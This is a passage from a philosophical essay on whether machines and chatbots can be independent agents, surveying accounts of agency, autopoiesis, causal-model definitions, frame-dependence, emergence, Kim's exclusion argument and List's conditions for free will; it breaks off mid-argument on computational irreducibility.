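Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde proposed a different set of conditions in 2009. An agent must be distinct from its environment (individuality), be a source of activity rather than only undergo what the environment does to it (interactional asymmetry), and regulate its activity according to some norm (normativity).

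Symons and Abumusab explain asymmetry by comparing a cloud with a gliding bird. The air carries both. The cloud's physical make-up and the weather together determine where it goes, and the cloud can do nothing to change how the weather affects it. The bird makes small movements that alter its path, which counts as asymmetry even if it can do so only at certain times. None of this requires a mind, and even simple precursors of living cells can meet the conditions.

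This improves on internal change alone because it explains how something can be independent of its surroundings while responding to them. The bird feels every gust but partly controls how each one affects it.

Shivering is a difficult case. It begins in the body, changes how the body exchanges heat with the air, and serves the norm of staying warm, but a woman who shivers has not acted in the way she does when she puts on a coat. Barandiaran and his colleagues, like the philosopher Tyler Burge, answer that the whole organism must carry out the behaviour, not just one of its subsystems. Symons and Abumusab suspect that this requirement does not apply to artefacts. Without it, however, a laptop that speeds up its fan would be doing something much like acting.

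A radio-controlled glider can make the same corrections as the bird and stand in the same relation to the air, but a pilot on the ground decides on each correction. Defenders can say that the pilot is part of the glider's environment, so the glider is not the source of its activity. This is surely right, but it means that asymmetry with the air is not enough to show that a system is the source of its activity. One has to check the system against everything outside it, which requires knowing the boundary between the system and its environment.

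Symons and Abumusab argue that chatbots meet all the conditions. They hold that taking part in a conversation is enough to give a chatbot a minimal individuality, and that its built-in constraints shape its replies, so it modulates the conversation and follows norms. One of their examples is Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot with 23 rules for ethical conversation.

Barandiaran himself disagrees. In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) conclude that a language model such as ChatGPT, which they call "a library-that-talks", lacks individuality because its activity neither produces it nor directly affects it. They also conclude that it lacks normativity, because it does not generate its own norms, and that it partly fails the asymmetry condition, because it is not the origin and sustained source of its interactions.

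Much of this dispute is about whose norms count. DeepMind wrote Sparrow's rules. If normativity only requires following norms, Sparrow has it, and so perhaps does a thermostat. If it requires producing them, Sparrow lacks it, and the definition needs an account of how a system produces a norm. The claim that a model's activity does not affect it is also open to question. Talking to a user normally leaves the model's weights unchanged, but each word the model produces becomes part of the input for the next. Its activity therefore affects the conversation, which counts as affecting the system if the conversation is part of the system.

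### Systems that produce themselves

Barandiaran and Almendros's complaint that a model is not the product of its own activity comes from a tradition in theoretical biology. In the 1970s Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela used the word autopoiesis for the way a living system continuously makes and assembles its own components. *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (Jaeger, 2023) explains autopoiesis in terms of constraints. A constraint limits what a physical process can do, as a pipe limits where water flows. A system has organisational closure when each of its constraints results from other constraints in the system and helps to produce at least one more.

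A cell works like this:

1. Its metabolism produces proteins, fats and nucleic acids.
2. These fold or assemble into working enzymes and membranes, but only under the right internal conditions.
3. The membranes and their transport proteins maintain those conditions by controlling what enters and leaves.
4. The enzymes keep the metabolism going.

The cell is closed but not isolated, since it needs a constant supply of matter and energy. Some self-sustaining processes are not closed. For example, a candle flame melts the wax that feeds it but does not make the candle.

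The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen proposed a more abstract version, called closure to efficient causation. An efficient cause, in Aristotle's sense, is whatever makes a thing, as a carpenter makes a table from wood. Let *f* be the metabolism that turns nutrients *A* into products *B*. Because *f* wears out, something else, Φ, must rebuild it from *B*, and a further process, β, must replace Φ. Adding a new repairer for each repairer would never end. Rosen showed that under certain mathematical conditions *B* can itself supply β, so the system produces all of its own efficient causes.

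Closure appeals to people who want an independent agent because it seems to supply goals that nobody assigned. Jaeger argues that an organism's basic goal is to keep producing itself, and that nobody gave it that goal. In his 2018 account of causal independence, the biologist Keith Farnsworth similarly holds that autonomous agency needs both organisational closure and a goal embodied in the system, and that so far only organisms have both. He also suggests that information-theoretic measures might quantify the resulting autonomy.

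On Jaeger's account, language models act on someone's behalf or do not act at all, because people supply their objectives, their data and the computers they run on. He does not expect larger models to be different, because he holds that agency depends on how a system is organised, not on its size.

He concedes that software can imitate closure. Researchers have written programs that rewrite their own rules, and have produced self-reproducing patterns in cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to simple rules. But he argues that an imitation remains separate from the hardware. In a living cell, the machinery that reads the genes is itself made by reading them, whereas no program builds the processor it runs on.

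That difference is real, but it may distinguish living from non-living things rather than agents from non-agents. Rosen offered his closure as the defining mark of an organism, and Jaeger introduces autopoiesis to explain what separates living from non-living matter. A patient in a deep coma still has a closed organisation, but her cells' upkeep is not something she does. Jaeger can accept this, because he says closure is not sufficient and an agent must also initiate behaviour suited to its environment, as a bacterium does when it swims towards food. But then the behaviour makes something an agent, and closure is at most a precondition.

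There are also reasons to doubt that it is a precondition. A factory-made heart valve constrains the flow of a man's blood, but the letters he posts are no less his own. Defenders can reply that one foreign part hardly matters in a body that otherwise makes itself, but they would then have to say how many would matter, and why. A hunger striker is a harder case, since she works against her body's upkeep, yet few acts are more plainly a person's own. Jaeger mentions self-sacrifice and suicide as exceptions, and explains most self-sacrifice by its benefit to relatives or to others of the same species. This might explain how such behaviour evolved, but the refusal is presumably hers because of her reasons for it.

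Closure has one advantage over the conditions on chatbots. A cell makes its own membrane, so an observer does not have to decide where the cell's boundary is.

### Control that a system makes for itself

Other writers look for independence in how a system controls its behaviour, whatever the system is made of. Boden (1993), in *Autonomy and Artificiality*, began with two conflicting intuitions. Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, had described an ant's winding path as a series of simple reactions to the ground in front of it. If the ground determines the path, the ant seems to have little autonomy. But engineers building insect-like robots in the early 1990s considered a robot autonomous if its body suited it to react directly to its surroundings, and not if it executed a programmer's detailed plan.

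Boden's solution was to treat autonomy as a matter of degree, with three aspects:

- how far behaviour depends on inner mechanisms that the creature's own past has shaped, and not only on its present surroundings;
- how far those mechanisms are self-generated and not imposed from outside;
- how far the creature can reflect on them or selectively modify them.

An adult human does well on every aspect. The main problem is the idea of self-generated control. Boden's example is Craig Reynolds's simulation of flocking, in which each bird keeps a minimum distance from other objects, matches its neighbours' speed and direction, and moves towards the middle of the group. The flock divides around an obstacle and rejoins on the far side, although none of the rules mentions flocks or obstacles of that kind. For Boden, such behaviour is self-generated because the designer did not specify it in advance.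 Yet a flock is not a plausible agent, and it does not decide to divide around an obstacle. Boden could reply that the flock has only one of the three aspects, since its past does not shape its rules and it cannot revise them.

Her case of evolved robots is harder to answer. Dave Cliff, Inman Harvey and Phil Husbands used simulated evolution to adjust the networks controlling insect-like robots. If a task did not require whiskers, the whiskers could lose their connections and the eyes could take over that part of the network. Neither a programmer nor a robot chose this arrangement, which developed over many generations. The control is self-generated if the "self" is the whole evolving population, but an individual robot inherits it.

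Boden also admits that evolutionary programs modify themselves without anything like the conscious deliberation that many people regard as central to human autonomy. On the other hand, people sometimes treat unthinking spontaneity as a sign of freedom. Treating autonomy as a matter of degree accommodates both views, but it rules out any simple identification of autonomy with a process. Boden gives three things to look for but no rule for combining them, so there is no way to compare a system that is strongly shaped by its past but cannot revise anything with one that revises itself constantly and remembers little.

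The computer scientists Michael Luck and Mark d'Inverno define autonomy by where an agent's goals come from. In their 1995 framework, an agent is anything with goals, including goals given to it by others. An autonomous agent also has motivations, from which it generates its own goals. A robot vacuum cleaner with a built-in drive to keep its battery charged would count as autonomous when it adopts the goal of returning to its dock. One can object that the maker installed the drive, but requiring self-generated motivations as well would again exclude human beings. Defenders therefore do better to require only that an agent have motivations, whatever their source, and accept that the cleaner chooses its goal independently of its operator but not of its maker.

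### Adapting when actions have different effects

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) offers the most precise of these definitions. It defines an agent as a system that would change its policy, the rule by which it chooses its actions, if those actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets prices to maximise profit is an agent by this definition, because it would set different prices if it learned that customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

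Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right, but ice makes it slip the opposite way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and if it chooses left, the probability is 0.3. If an experimenter instead puts the cheese on the left nine times out of ten, these two probabilities swap, and a mouse that seeks cheese will start choosing left once it learns this over repeated trials. It would also switch if the cheese were still on the right with probability 0.9 but the ice made the mouse slip three times out of four.

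Further experiments can identify the mouse's goal. If its position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, the mouse would stop adjusting to the ice, so position matters to it only as a means. It adjusts to where the cheese is even though nothing further depends on getting it, so getting the cheese is its goal. Kenton and colleagues turn this procedure into an algorithm. They prove that the algorithm correctly identifies decisions and goals if certain assumptions hold, including that every agent responds in the best possible way to each change.

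The definition handles the agreed cases well, since people usually change what they do when they hear that its consequences have changed, and a recording does not. An existing thermostat is not an agent under this definition, because it would go on switching the heater on in the cold even if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Similarly, for most programs that learn by trial and reward and then stop learning, the training process is an agent but the finished program generally is not.

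The thermostat counts as an agent only if the system includes its maker. Kenton and colleagues regard this as an insight, because simple agents often owe much of their goal-directedness to whatever created them. But it is awkward for anyone who wants to know whether a machine is independent of its maker. The newly hatched cuckoo would presumably keep pushing eggs out of the nest even if this no longer benefited it, so the bird by itself also fails the test. One could add natural selection to the system, but then the agent would no longer be the bird, even though the bird pushed out the eggs.

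Puppets provide a different kind of counterexample. Kenton and colleagues point out that if a model omits a decision but includes its immediate effects, the algorithm will label those effects as decisions. Suppose a researcher records the movements of a puppet's arms but leaves out the puppeteer's hands. The arms move differently when the stage changes, so the algorithm would identify the puppet as an agent. The researcher could add the hands to the model, which is easy when the strings are visible but harder with a deployed chatbot, because a company's staff may be adjusting its instructions out of sight.

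The algorithm can also merge two agents into one. When a human and a robot assistant share exactly the same goal, it assigns all their decisions to a single agent. Kenton and colleagues consider this an error, caused by the case breaking one of their assumptions, and hope to correct it. The error matters here because people most need to distinguish an assistant's acts from its operator's in cases like this, where the two share a goal.

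*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) raises two other objections. Someone has to label by hand which variables describe events and which describe the mechanisms behind them, and the answer can only be yes or no. The paper proposes a graded measure of goal-directedness instead.

### No one left in authority

Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, makes independence depend on something outside the machine. On this account, a system is an agent if perception, standing commitments, a judgement of what matters, constraints and feedback together organise its behaviour. Whether the agent is autonomous is a separate question. It is delegated while someone holds a mandate over it, and autonomous otherwise. A mandate is a record that a person or organisation creates by authorising the agent to act on their behalf, and that they can revoke.

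Ferreira distinguishes this from two things that people often confuse with it, the origin of the agent's goals and its ownership. If a builder keeps no authority over an agent, the agent is autonomous from its first step, even though its goals came from the builder. An owner may also be able to shut down an autonomous agent without having any mandate over what it does. AlphaZero would be autonomous in this sense, but a so-called autonomous car is not, however well it drives, because its owner sets the destination and can override the trip.

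If this is what independence means, it cannot be identical with any process inside a machine. Suppose a customer cancels an assistant's mandate and the assistant keeps running the same program. It changes from a delegated agent to an autonomous one only because its relation to the customer has changed.

The definition is clear and probably useful for assigning responsibility, but it does not determine which acts are a system's own. An estate agent works under a mandate and still does the negotiating herself. Ferreira would agree, because delegated agents are agents too. What makes an act the system's own must then be how its behaviour is organised, and the absence of a mandate adds only that the system answers to nobody for the act. The definition also has hard cases as an account of authority. The owner of Dennett's robot never gave up his authority over it, but he is unconscious for four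 centuries and cannot revoke anything in that time, so it is hard to say whether his mandate is still in force.

### Whether independence depends on a frame

Several of these definitions can be applied only after someone has made a choice. Floridi and Sanders's definition requires a level of abstraction, Barandiaran and his colleagues' requires a boundary between the system and its environment, and Kenton and colleagues' requires a list of variables. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that such choices are unavoidable. They start from four conditions, adapted mainly from Barandiaran and his colleagues: an agent has a boundary, is the source of its actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour in pursuit of that goal. They then argue that each condition depends on a reference frame, which is the set of commitments one needs to decide whether a system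 meets the conditions.

The physicist Niels Bohr described a person holding a stick, which may count as part of the person or of the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing with it. Similarly, one can draw the boundary of a learning program around its entire neural network and random-number generator, or around only the last few layers. This choice can change quantities such as the best available policy.

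**Source of action.** A bird is the source of its wingbeats, but a wall hit by a wrecking ball is not the source of its fall. Abel and colleagues argue that identifying the source depends on how the system is modeled. They rely on Kenton and colleagues' finding that the variables in a causal model determine which parts of it are decisions. In the actor-critic method of machine learning, for instance, one component chooses actions and another predicts how much reward they will bring. A detailed model contains two agents and a coarser model contains one, and Kenton and colleagues consider both accurate.

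**Goal.** Any system can be described as having a goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°C behaves as if it wanted 20°C, and a rock behaves as if it wanted to roll downhill. Mathematically, if every outcome has a value of zero, every action is equally good, so that assignment of values fits any behavior. Separating meaningful goals from empty ones therefore requires a further principle, such as a preference for simple or useful explanations.

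**Adaptation.** A program with a fixed policy may respond differently to different inputs but always gives the same response to the same input. It adapts if any change of output counts as adaptation, but not if the policy itself must change. Suppose someone tells a language model that a command which used to save a file now deletes it, and the model stops using the command. One can say that the model changed its policy, as Kenton and colleagues require, or that it has one fixed policy that takes account of what people tell it.

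Because an agent must meet all the conditions, Abel and colleagues conclude that agency itself depends on the frame. They acknowledge that they have neither a mathematical definition of a frame nor a formal proof.

The argument is persuasive that agency depends on a frame, but less persuasive that the choice of frame is arbitrary. Several frames may be possible without being equally good. Assigning zero value to everything fits any behaviour because it predicts none, which is a good reason to reject it. Intervention also helps, since moving the cheese distinguishes a mouse that wants cheese from one that merely likes going right. The paper's evidence about boundaries comes largely from software, where programmers set them. A cell makes its own boundary, so defenders of organisational closure can say that its individuality is not up to an observer. But a human body maintains itself as a whole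 and also contains trillions of cells that maintain themselves. Biology narrows the options, though someone still has to say whether the agent is the cell or the person.

Agency could depend on a frame and still be real, as velocity does. A passenger asleep on a train is at rest relative to the carriage and moving at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the track. Both statements are true, whatever anyone thinks. Similarly, once an observer has chosen the variables for the mouse, experiments determine whether it adapts, and the observer can be wrong about it. Independence could therefore still be identical with a process, as long as the identity includes the frame. A system would then be independent relative to a particular boundary and description.

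Physicists have exact rules for converting a velocity in one frame into a velocity in another, and observers in every frame agree about whether two trains collide. Nobody has comparable rules for agency. Without them, it is hard to tell whether observers using different frames are describing the same fact in different ways, as with the passenger, or describing different things, as when one person counts the cards on a table and another counts the packs.

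A passenger doesn't need to know which frame is the right one, but someone assigning blame usually does. CarynAI's boundary, for example, could go around the language model or around the whole service. Following Dennett, Abel and colleagues suggest that one might choose frames by how well they predict or explain, but they leave open which principles for choosing are defensible. An engineer trying to predict the next message might do best with the narrow boundary, while a lawyer acting for an offended user might do best with the wide one.

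## Whether independence can be real without being reducible

Existing definitions of independence may fail only because nobody has yet found the right process. But independence might also be a real feature of a machine without being identical to any process in it. Philosophers who take this view of minds or living things usually say that the feature "emerges". They use "emerges" for several different claims, some of which are compatible with reduction.

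### Properties that nobody could deduce

C.D. Broad gave a classic statement of emergence in 1925, contrasting it with mechanism. Mechanists and emergentists agree that a thing's parts and their arrangement determine how the whole behaves. Mechanists add that someone who knew enough about the parts, on their own or in simpler combinations, could in theory deduce that behaviour, which emergentists deny. Kim (2006), in *Emergence*, mentions Broad's example of silver chloride. Silver and chlorine in the right proportions and arrangement always produce a substance with the same characteristic properties, but Broad thought nobody could deduce those properties from knowledge of silver and chlorine alone.

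Chemistry was an unlucky example of irreducibility, because physicists later explained many chemical properties. Kim (1999), in *Making Sense of Emergence*, calls the mistake understandable, given the state of science before solid-state physics and molecular biology. Still, the example shows that failing to deduce a property today is poor evidence that it can never be deduced.

In *Varieties of Emergence*, Chalmers (2002) calls a phenomenon strongly emergent if truths about it are not deducible, even in principle, from truths at a lower level. He thinks there is exactly one clear case, consciousness. A colour-blind scientist who knew every physical fact about brains apparently still could not work out what it is like to see red. Chalmers accepts that copying someone's brain state would also copy her experience, but he thinks this would happen only because a further basic law of nature, of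 the kind Broad called trans-ordinal, connects the two.

If a delivery robot's independence were strongly emergent in this way, an engineer with a complete record of its circuits and surroundings could predict every turn of its wheels but could not deduce that the turns were the robot's own acts. She would need an additional law linking circuits of this kind to independence. It is hard to see how she could test that law, since the robot would move in exactly the same way if the law were false. The law also would not explain why the acts were the robot's own.

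Chalmers also describes a kind of strong emergence in which parts that form a certain large-scale configuration might behave in ways that the ordinary laws for those parts do not predict. If a robot's independence were of this kind, its transistors would depart from the laws of electronics. Chalmers considers this idea coherent and thinks quantum measurement may be an example on some interpretations, but he knows of no compelling evidence for it elsewhere. Computers seem especially unlikely to provide any, because manufacturers test chips to make sure they behave as designed.

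According to Chalmers, an ideal reasoner who knew all the physical facts and all the facts about consciousness could deduce everything else, including the facts of biology and economics. If so, independence is strongly emergent only if it depends on consciousness. It would depend on consciousness if an act belonged to someone only when someone experienced doing it. However, *Can AI systems have free will?* (List 2024) defines choice and control in terms that an outside observer can apply. By these definitions, a system could in principle choose and control its actions without experiencing anything.

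### A glider in the Game of Life

Weak emergence is a more modest idea, and the usual illustration is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised in the 1960s. It runs on an unlimited grid of square cells, each of which is alive or dead. At every step, all the cells update together:

- A living cell stays alive if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and otherwise dies.
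- A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its neighbours are alive.

A glider is a pattern of five living cells. Three form a horizontal row, the fourth is directly above the row's right-hand end, and the fifth is two cells above its middle. At the next step, the top cell and the left-hand end of the row die, because each has only one living neighbour. The other three survive. Two dead cells, one above the left-hand end of the row and one below its middle, have exactly three living neighbours and come alive. After four steps the original shape reappears one cell further down and to the right. The shape continues to travel diagonally in this way until it meets something, although the cells themselves stay in place.

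Chalmers calls a phenomenon weakly emergent if it is unexpected given the low-level rules. Gliders qualify, since few people would guess from Conway's rule that any pattern would travel. Bedau (1997), in *Weak Emergence*, gives a stricter definition that does not depend on what people expect. On his definition, a large-scale state is weakly emergent if it can be derived from the small-scale rules and external conditions, such as the starting pattern, but only by simulating the system one step at a time.

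A lone glider's journey does not meet this stricter definition. Working through four steps shows that after 4*n* steps the glider will be *n* cells further along the diagonal, however large *n* is. By contrast, the R pentomino, another five-cell pattern, grows irregularly and throws out gliders, and as far as anyone knows, the only way to find out whether it grows for ever is to run it. It settles down after 1,103 steps. If someone discovered a short cut, Bedau would say that the result had never been weakly emergent, because his definition concerns which derivations exist, whether or not anyone has found them.

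Bedau argues in *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence* that weakly emergent things reduce to their parts both in what they are and in what they cause, and that only their explanation resists shortening. Weak emergence alone would therefore not make a machine's independence irreducible in the way that opponents of identification usually want. According to *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, critics such as Wilson go further and object that weak emergence concerns only what people can know.

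Bedau replies by comparing two streams of gliders. In one, a disorderly patch of cells happens to emit six evenly spaced gliders, and the only explanation is the history of each cell. In the other, a glider gun, a configuration that emits a glider every 46 steps, produces the same kind of stream. The history of each cell explains this stream too, but it leaves out that the stream would have been the same after any change to the cells that left a similar gun. Bedau concludes that the gun is part of the structure of the world, not just a convenient way to describe the cells.

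A similar contrast applies to machines. A damaged robot vacuum cleaner might run into its charging dock by accident six nights in a row. A working one goes there because its battery is low, and it would still get there if someone moved the dock. Describing the working machine as "heading for its dock" therefore captures something that a list of its wheel movements would leave out. But this does not make the machine an agent, since the same kind of robustness is found in a glider gun and in a film, which shows the same story on any projector.

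### The exclusion argument

Jaegwon Kim's exclusion argument challenges the view that a higher-level property can be irreducible and also have effects. Defenders of irreducible independence need it to have effects, because independence that had no effect on what a machine did could hardly make the machine's actions its own.

Suppose a delivery robot's aversion to stairs, *M*₁, leads it to plan a route by the ramp, *M*₂. Let *P*₁ and *P*₂ be the exact states of its circuits on which the aversion and the plan depend. The argument, as Kim gave it in 2006, then runs as follows:

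1. *M*₁ causes *M*₂.
2. *P*₂ guarantees *M*₂, whatever happened beforehand.
3. So *M*₁ can cause *M*₂ only by causing *P*₂.
4. *P*₁ guarantees *M*₁.
5. Since *P*₁ is sufficient for *M*₁, and *M*₁ is sufficient for *P*₂, *P*₁ is sufficient for *P*₂ and therefore counts as its cause.
6. *M*₁ then has no work left to do, unless *P*₂ has two separate causes, each of which would have been enough.
7. So either *M*₁ is nothing over and above *P*₁, or it has no effects of its own.

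The third step introduces downward causation, in which something at a higher level affects the parts from which it emerges. One might try to avoid step 6 by treating *M*₁ as a link in a causal chain from *P*₁ to *P*₂. Kim rejects this because *P*₁ does not cause *M*₁ in the ordinary sense. The circuits do not first reach a certain state and then produce an aversion that affects other circuits.

Positing two sufficient causes is also unattractive. A man may die because two assassins shoot him at the same moment, but it would be strange if every decision of every robot involved such a coincidence. Even if it did, the robot's aversion would add nothing to what its circuits already contribute.

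### Functional reduction

Kim's argument leaves reducible properties alone, since a property that is nothing over and above its physical base cannot compete with it. His account of reduction differs from Nagel's, which relied on bridge laws. A bridge law might say that pain occurs whenever certain nerve fibres fire, but an emergentist wants to know why that law holds. Kim's alternative, functional reduction, has three stages:

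1. Define the property by its causal role, that is, by what produces it and what it produces.
2. Find the physical states or mechanisms that play this role, which philosophers call its realisers.
3. Explain how the realisers do so.

His example, which he admits is simplified, is the gene. A gene is defined as whatever transmits characteristics from parents to offspring. Biologists discovered that DNA does this and worked out how. Given that definition, there is no further bridge law between genes and DNA to explain.

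An engineer could try the same with a delivery robot. She might define independence as having an internal state that the robot's past helps produce and that changes its route when the consequences of that route change, even if the operator sends no instructions. She might then find that a stored map and a route-planning program play this role, and explain how they do it. The robot's independence in this instance would be nothing more than the working of its map and planner.

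The second and third stages are ordinary engineering, but the first is much harder for independence than for genes. Biologists broadly agreed on what genes did before they knew what genes were made of, but there is no similar agreement about what independence does. If a museum's talking figure of Lincoln also satisfies the engineer's definition, the engineer may have successfully reduced something other than what people meant by independence.

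Kim thinks we can already imagine designing machines with cognitive capacities such as inference and using information to guide behaviour, but he doubts that anyone could define conscious experience functionally. So on his view, as on Chalmers's, independence is more likely to be reducible if it consists of cognitive capacities than if it requires experience. But a property that doesn't fit Kim's model need not be mysterious, since *Functional reduction and emergence in the physical sciences* (2006) argues that the model fails even for some properties in physics.

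### Replies to Kim

Putnam's multiple realisability argument implies that an aversion to stairs isn't identical with any one circuit state, because many different circuits could produce it, and so could living brain tissue. Accepting this argument means rejecting the first option in step 7, but not the causal steps before it.

Kim had already allowed for this, since functional reduction permits any number of realisers. He argues that each instance of a functional property has exactly the causal powers of whatever realises it. This robot's aversion today is therefore nothing more than the state of its circuits, even if another robot's aversion is something else. That may be enough of a reduction for someone who wants to know whether a particular act was the robot's own.

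Kim thinks that properties with very different realisers are unsuitable for scientific laws. If so, "independence" in general might be a useful word that groups together different processes in bacteria, people and robots. Bedau gives a reason to doubt this. Traffic jams reliably form when traffic density passes a critical level, even though the cars and their journeys differ, so different realisers can follow a common law. Nobody has found a comparable law for independent systems, though perhaps few people have looked for one.

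**Constitution.** Bedau rejects the competition between causes in step 6. When an ocean wave knocks down a sandcastle, it displaces each grain of sand at the top. The wave and its water molecules are not rival causes of this, because the wave consists of moving molecules. Similarly, the robot's aversion and its circuits are not rival causes if the circuits constitute the aversion. The aversion also doesn't have to alter the circuit state it currently depends on, since it affects only later states. Bedau's defence of higher-level causation is convincing, but it relies on accepting that the aversion is nothing over and above the circuits.

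A believer in strong emergence can also reject step 6 by arguing that *P*₁ leads to *P*₂ only because of a special law about systems that have *M*₁, and that the laws of electronics alone would have produced a different state. The aversion would then have a causal effect and remain irreducible. This reply is consistent, but it predicts departures from the laws of electronics that nobody has observed in a robot.

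**Causes as difference-makers.** List offers an account of causation that denies step 3. He says that a mental state is the difference-making cause of an action if two things are true:

- Without the mental state, the person would not have performed the action.
- With the mental state, the person would also perform the action in other similar circumstances.

If a committee member intends to vote yes, for example, her intention, rather than the precise state of her brain, is the difference-making cause of her raised arm, because a slightly different brain state would usually have gone with the same intention and the same vote. Likewise, the robot's aversion to stairs is the difference-making cause of its plan to use the ramp. It would not have made that plan without the aversion, but it would have made the same plan if one voltage in its circuits had been slightly different. The aversion need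 not also be the difference-making cause of *P*₂, the exact circuit state, because that depends on the exact state beforehand.

Kim thought his argument would also succeed if a cause is roughly a condition without which the effect would not have happened. That seems right about the exact circuit states but wrong about the plan. List's account therefore gives good reason to say that robots, like people, sometimes do things because of their aims.

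List thinks that detailed physical states are too fine-grained to explain human actions, but this does not show that a machine's aims are irreducible, because software can be simpler. If a robot's aversion is stored as a single 1 in its memory, changing that digit changes its route, and an engineer can identify the digit that makes the difference. Even in a neural network, where many numbers may jointly encode an aim, researchers may be able to specify the pattern that makes the difference.

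**Indeterminacy.** Henry Potter and Kevin Mitchell deny step 5 in *Naturalising Agent Causation* (2022). They offer eight criteria for a system that is itself a cause, each of which a system can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- Thermodynamic autonomy: it keeps itself out of equilibrium with its surroundings.
- Persistence: it maintains itself over time.
- Endogenous activity: it is active without waiting for a stimulus.
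- Holistic integration: its parts depend on one another so closely that one cannot treat them as separate causes. (Integrated information is one attempt to measure something similar.)
- Low-level indeterminacy: the physical details do not settle everything that happens next.
- Multiple realisability: different detailed states can have the same significance for the whole.
- Historicity: its past has shaped how it now responds.
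- Agent-level normativity: things can go well or badly for the system itself.

Low-level indeterminacy matters most to Kim's argument. If *P*₁ leaves several later states possible, it is not sufficient for *P*₂, and the organisation of the whole system may help determine which one occurs. The philosopher Morton Beckner made a similar proposal, and Bedau objects that nothing guarantees indeterminacy where and when the higher level requires it. Bedau also thinks it would be mysterious if the whole determined what the parts left open.

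The criterion counts against digital machines in particular, because engineers design circuits so that small random disturbances do not change a 0 into a 1. Many chatbots choose their words partly at random, but a program often generates the random numbers by a fixed rule. It would be odd if adding a truly random source made a chatbot's replies more its own, since unpredictability does not make a die an agent. The other criteria seem more relevant to ownership, but there is no agreed rule for combining them, just as there is none for Boden's three aspects of autonomy.

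### Real patterns and the best explanation

Daniel Dennett's position avoids a choice between identifying independence with a mechanism and calling it an illusion. In *Real Patterns* (1991), he proposed that a pattern in some data is real if it allows a description more efficient than listing every element, whether or not anyone has thought of that description. Gliders in Conway's Game of Life were one of his examples. Recording every cell of a 300-by-300 grid for 1,000 steps takes 90 million entries. If a glider crosses an otherwise empty grid, its starting position and direction and the game's rule are enough to reconstruct all of them.

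Dennett thinks that beliefs and desires are real in much the same way. A neighbour who knows that a woman wants to catch the 8.15 train can predict that she will leave home in time, without knowing anything about her neurons. The prediction may fail, for example if she forgets her keys and goes back. Dennett accepts that two observers may find different patterns in the same data, one simpler and the other more accurate, and that there may be no further fact about which is right. If independence is a real pattern, an observer can be mistaken about it, but some cases may have no single correct answer.

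Something can be a real pattern without being an agent. People watching a film predict what the detective will do from her aims, and their predictions are far more efficient than a list of every coloured dot on the screen. The pattern is real, but the film only depicts an agent. The characters that language models play may be real patterns in the same sense.

List starts from Dennett's approach but is more of a realist about what it reveals. He thinks a system has free will if it meets three conditions:

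- It is an intentional agent, which acts towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- It sometimes has alternative courses of action to choose from.
- Its own intentional states are the difference-making causes of what it does.

List says that to find out whether a machine meets these conditions, we should ask whether the best explanation of its behaviour treats it as an agent that chooses, rather than look for a mysterious extra ingredient or for algorithms that break their own rules. He regards a successful explanation of this kind as evidence of agency, just as a driving licence is evidence that its holder can drive, though someone could be able to drive without having a licence.

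The detective in the film fails the condition about causes. The detective's aims explain the story, but they make no difference to which frame comes next, because the recording has already fixed the order. In a puppet show, the puppeteer's intentions make the difference, not the puppet's. List's conditions therefore separate agents from representations better than real patterns alone do.

The condition about alternatives looks harder for a computer to meet, because a deterministic program always does the same thing from exactly the same state. List replies that what is possible depends on the level of description. Suppose a robot has four detailed states, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, and always goes from *a* to *c* and from *b* to *d*. If we describe the robot by its aims and plans, *a* and *b* may both count as "undecided", while *c* counts as "taking the ramp" and *d* as "taking the lift". The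 robot may then go either way from the undecided state, even though each detailed state of its circuits allows only one next step.

A critic may say that the alternatives appear only because the description leaves out details. The result of a coin toss is also open if the description leaves out how hard somebody flipped the coin. List can reply that supposing the coin chooses between heads and tails does not explain the result any better. Having more than one possible outcome does not make something an agent, and whether it chooses between them depends on whether treating it as an agent explains its behavior better.

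List applies the same standard to a chess computer. We can say that it wants to win and chooses the best move, or that a fixed function maps each position to the next. The second explanation seems equally adequate and by some standards simpler, so he declines to credit the computer with free will, and he treats thermostats the same way. But he adds that if a system were so complex that non-agential explanations became infeasible in practice, we could say about it what we say about people.

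This makes the verdict depend uncomfortably on how good the available explanations are. As with the Lovelace Test, a machine could lose its independence without changing, because an engineer had found a non-agential explanation of it. List can avoid this problem by insisting that explanations are only evidence, so the engineer would have shown that the machine was never an agent. But List would then have to use the three conditions to say what the explanations are evidence of, without referring to anyone's explanatory needs.

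The philosopher Sven Nyholm raises another objection that concerns independence more directly. Machines often act only when people tell them to, so Nyholm thinks we should regard their agency as part of a collaboration in which humans start and supervise the work. List replies that a system might exercise agency only while carrying out a task, just as a hibernating animal's agency is dormant for part of the year. That is plausible, but it means that a system with free will in List's sense may still depend on its operator for every task.

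### Behaviour with no short cut

Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and computer scientist, calls a process computationally irreducible if no method of predicting what it will do is essentially shorter than running it. Bedau equates this with weak emergence. Some writers see irreducibility as a physical basis for independence, since even the maker of such a machine would have to run it to find out what it would do.

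Azadi (2025), in *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency*, makes the connection formally. On his definition, a system is autonomous if it has internal states that do not depend only on its present input, generates some of its actions from its own internal logic, and both reads from and writes to its environment. His argument then proceeds in stages:

1. An autonomous system that can achieve arbitrary goals must be able to carry out any computation that a universal computer can.
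2. For any such system, some question about its future is undecidable, which means that no program can answer it correctly for every starting state.
3. Where a question about the system's long-term behaviour is undecidable, some of its behaviour is computationally irreducible.

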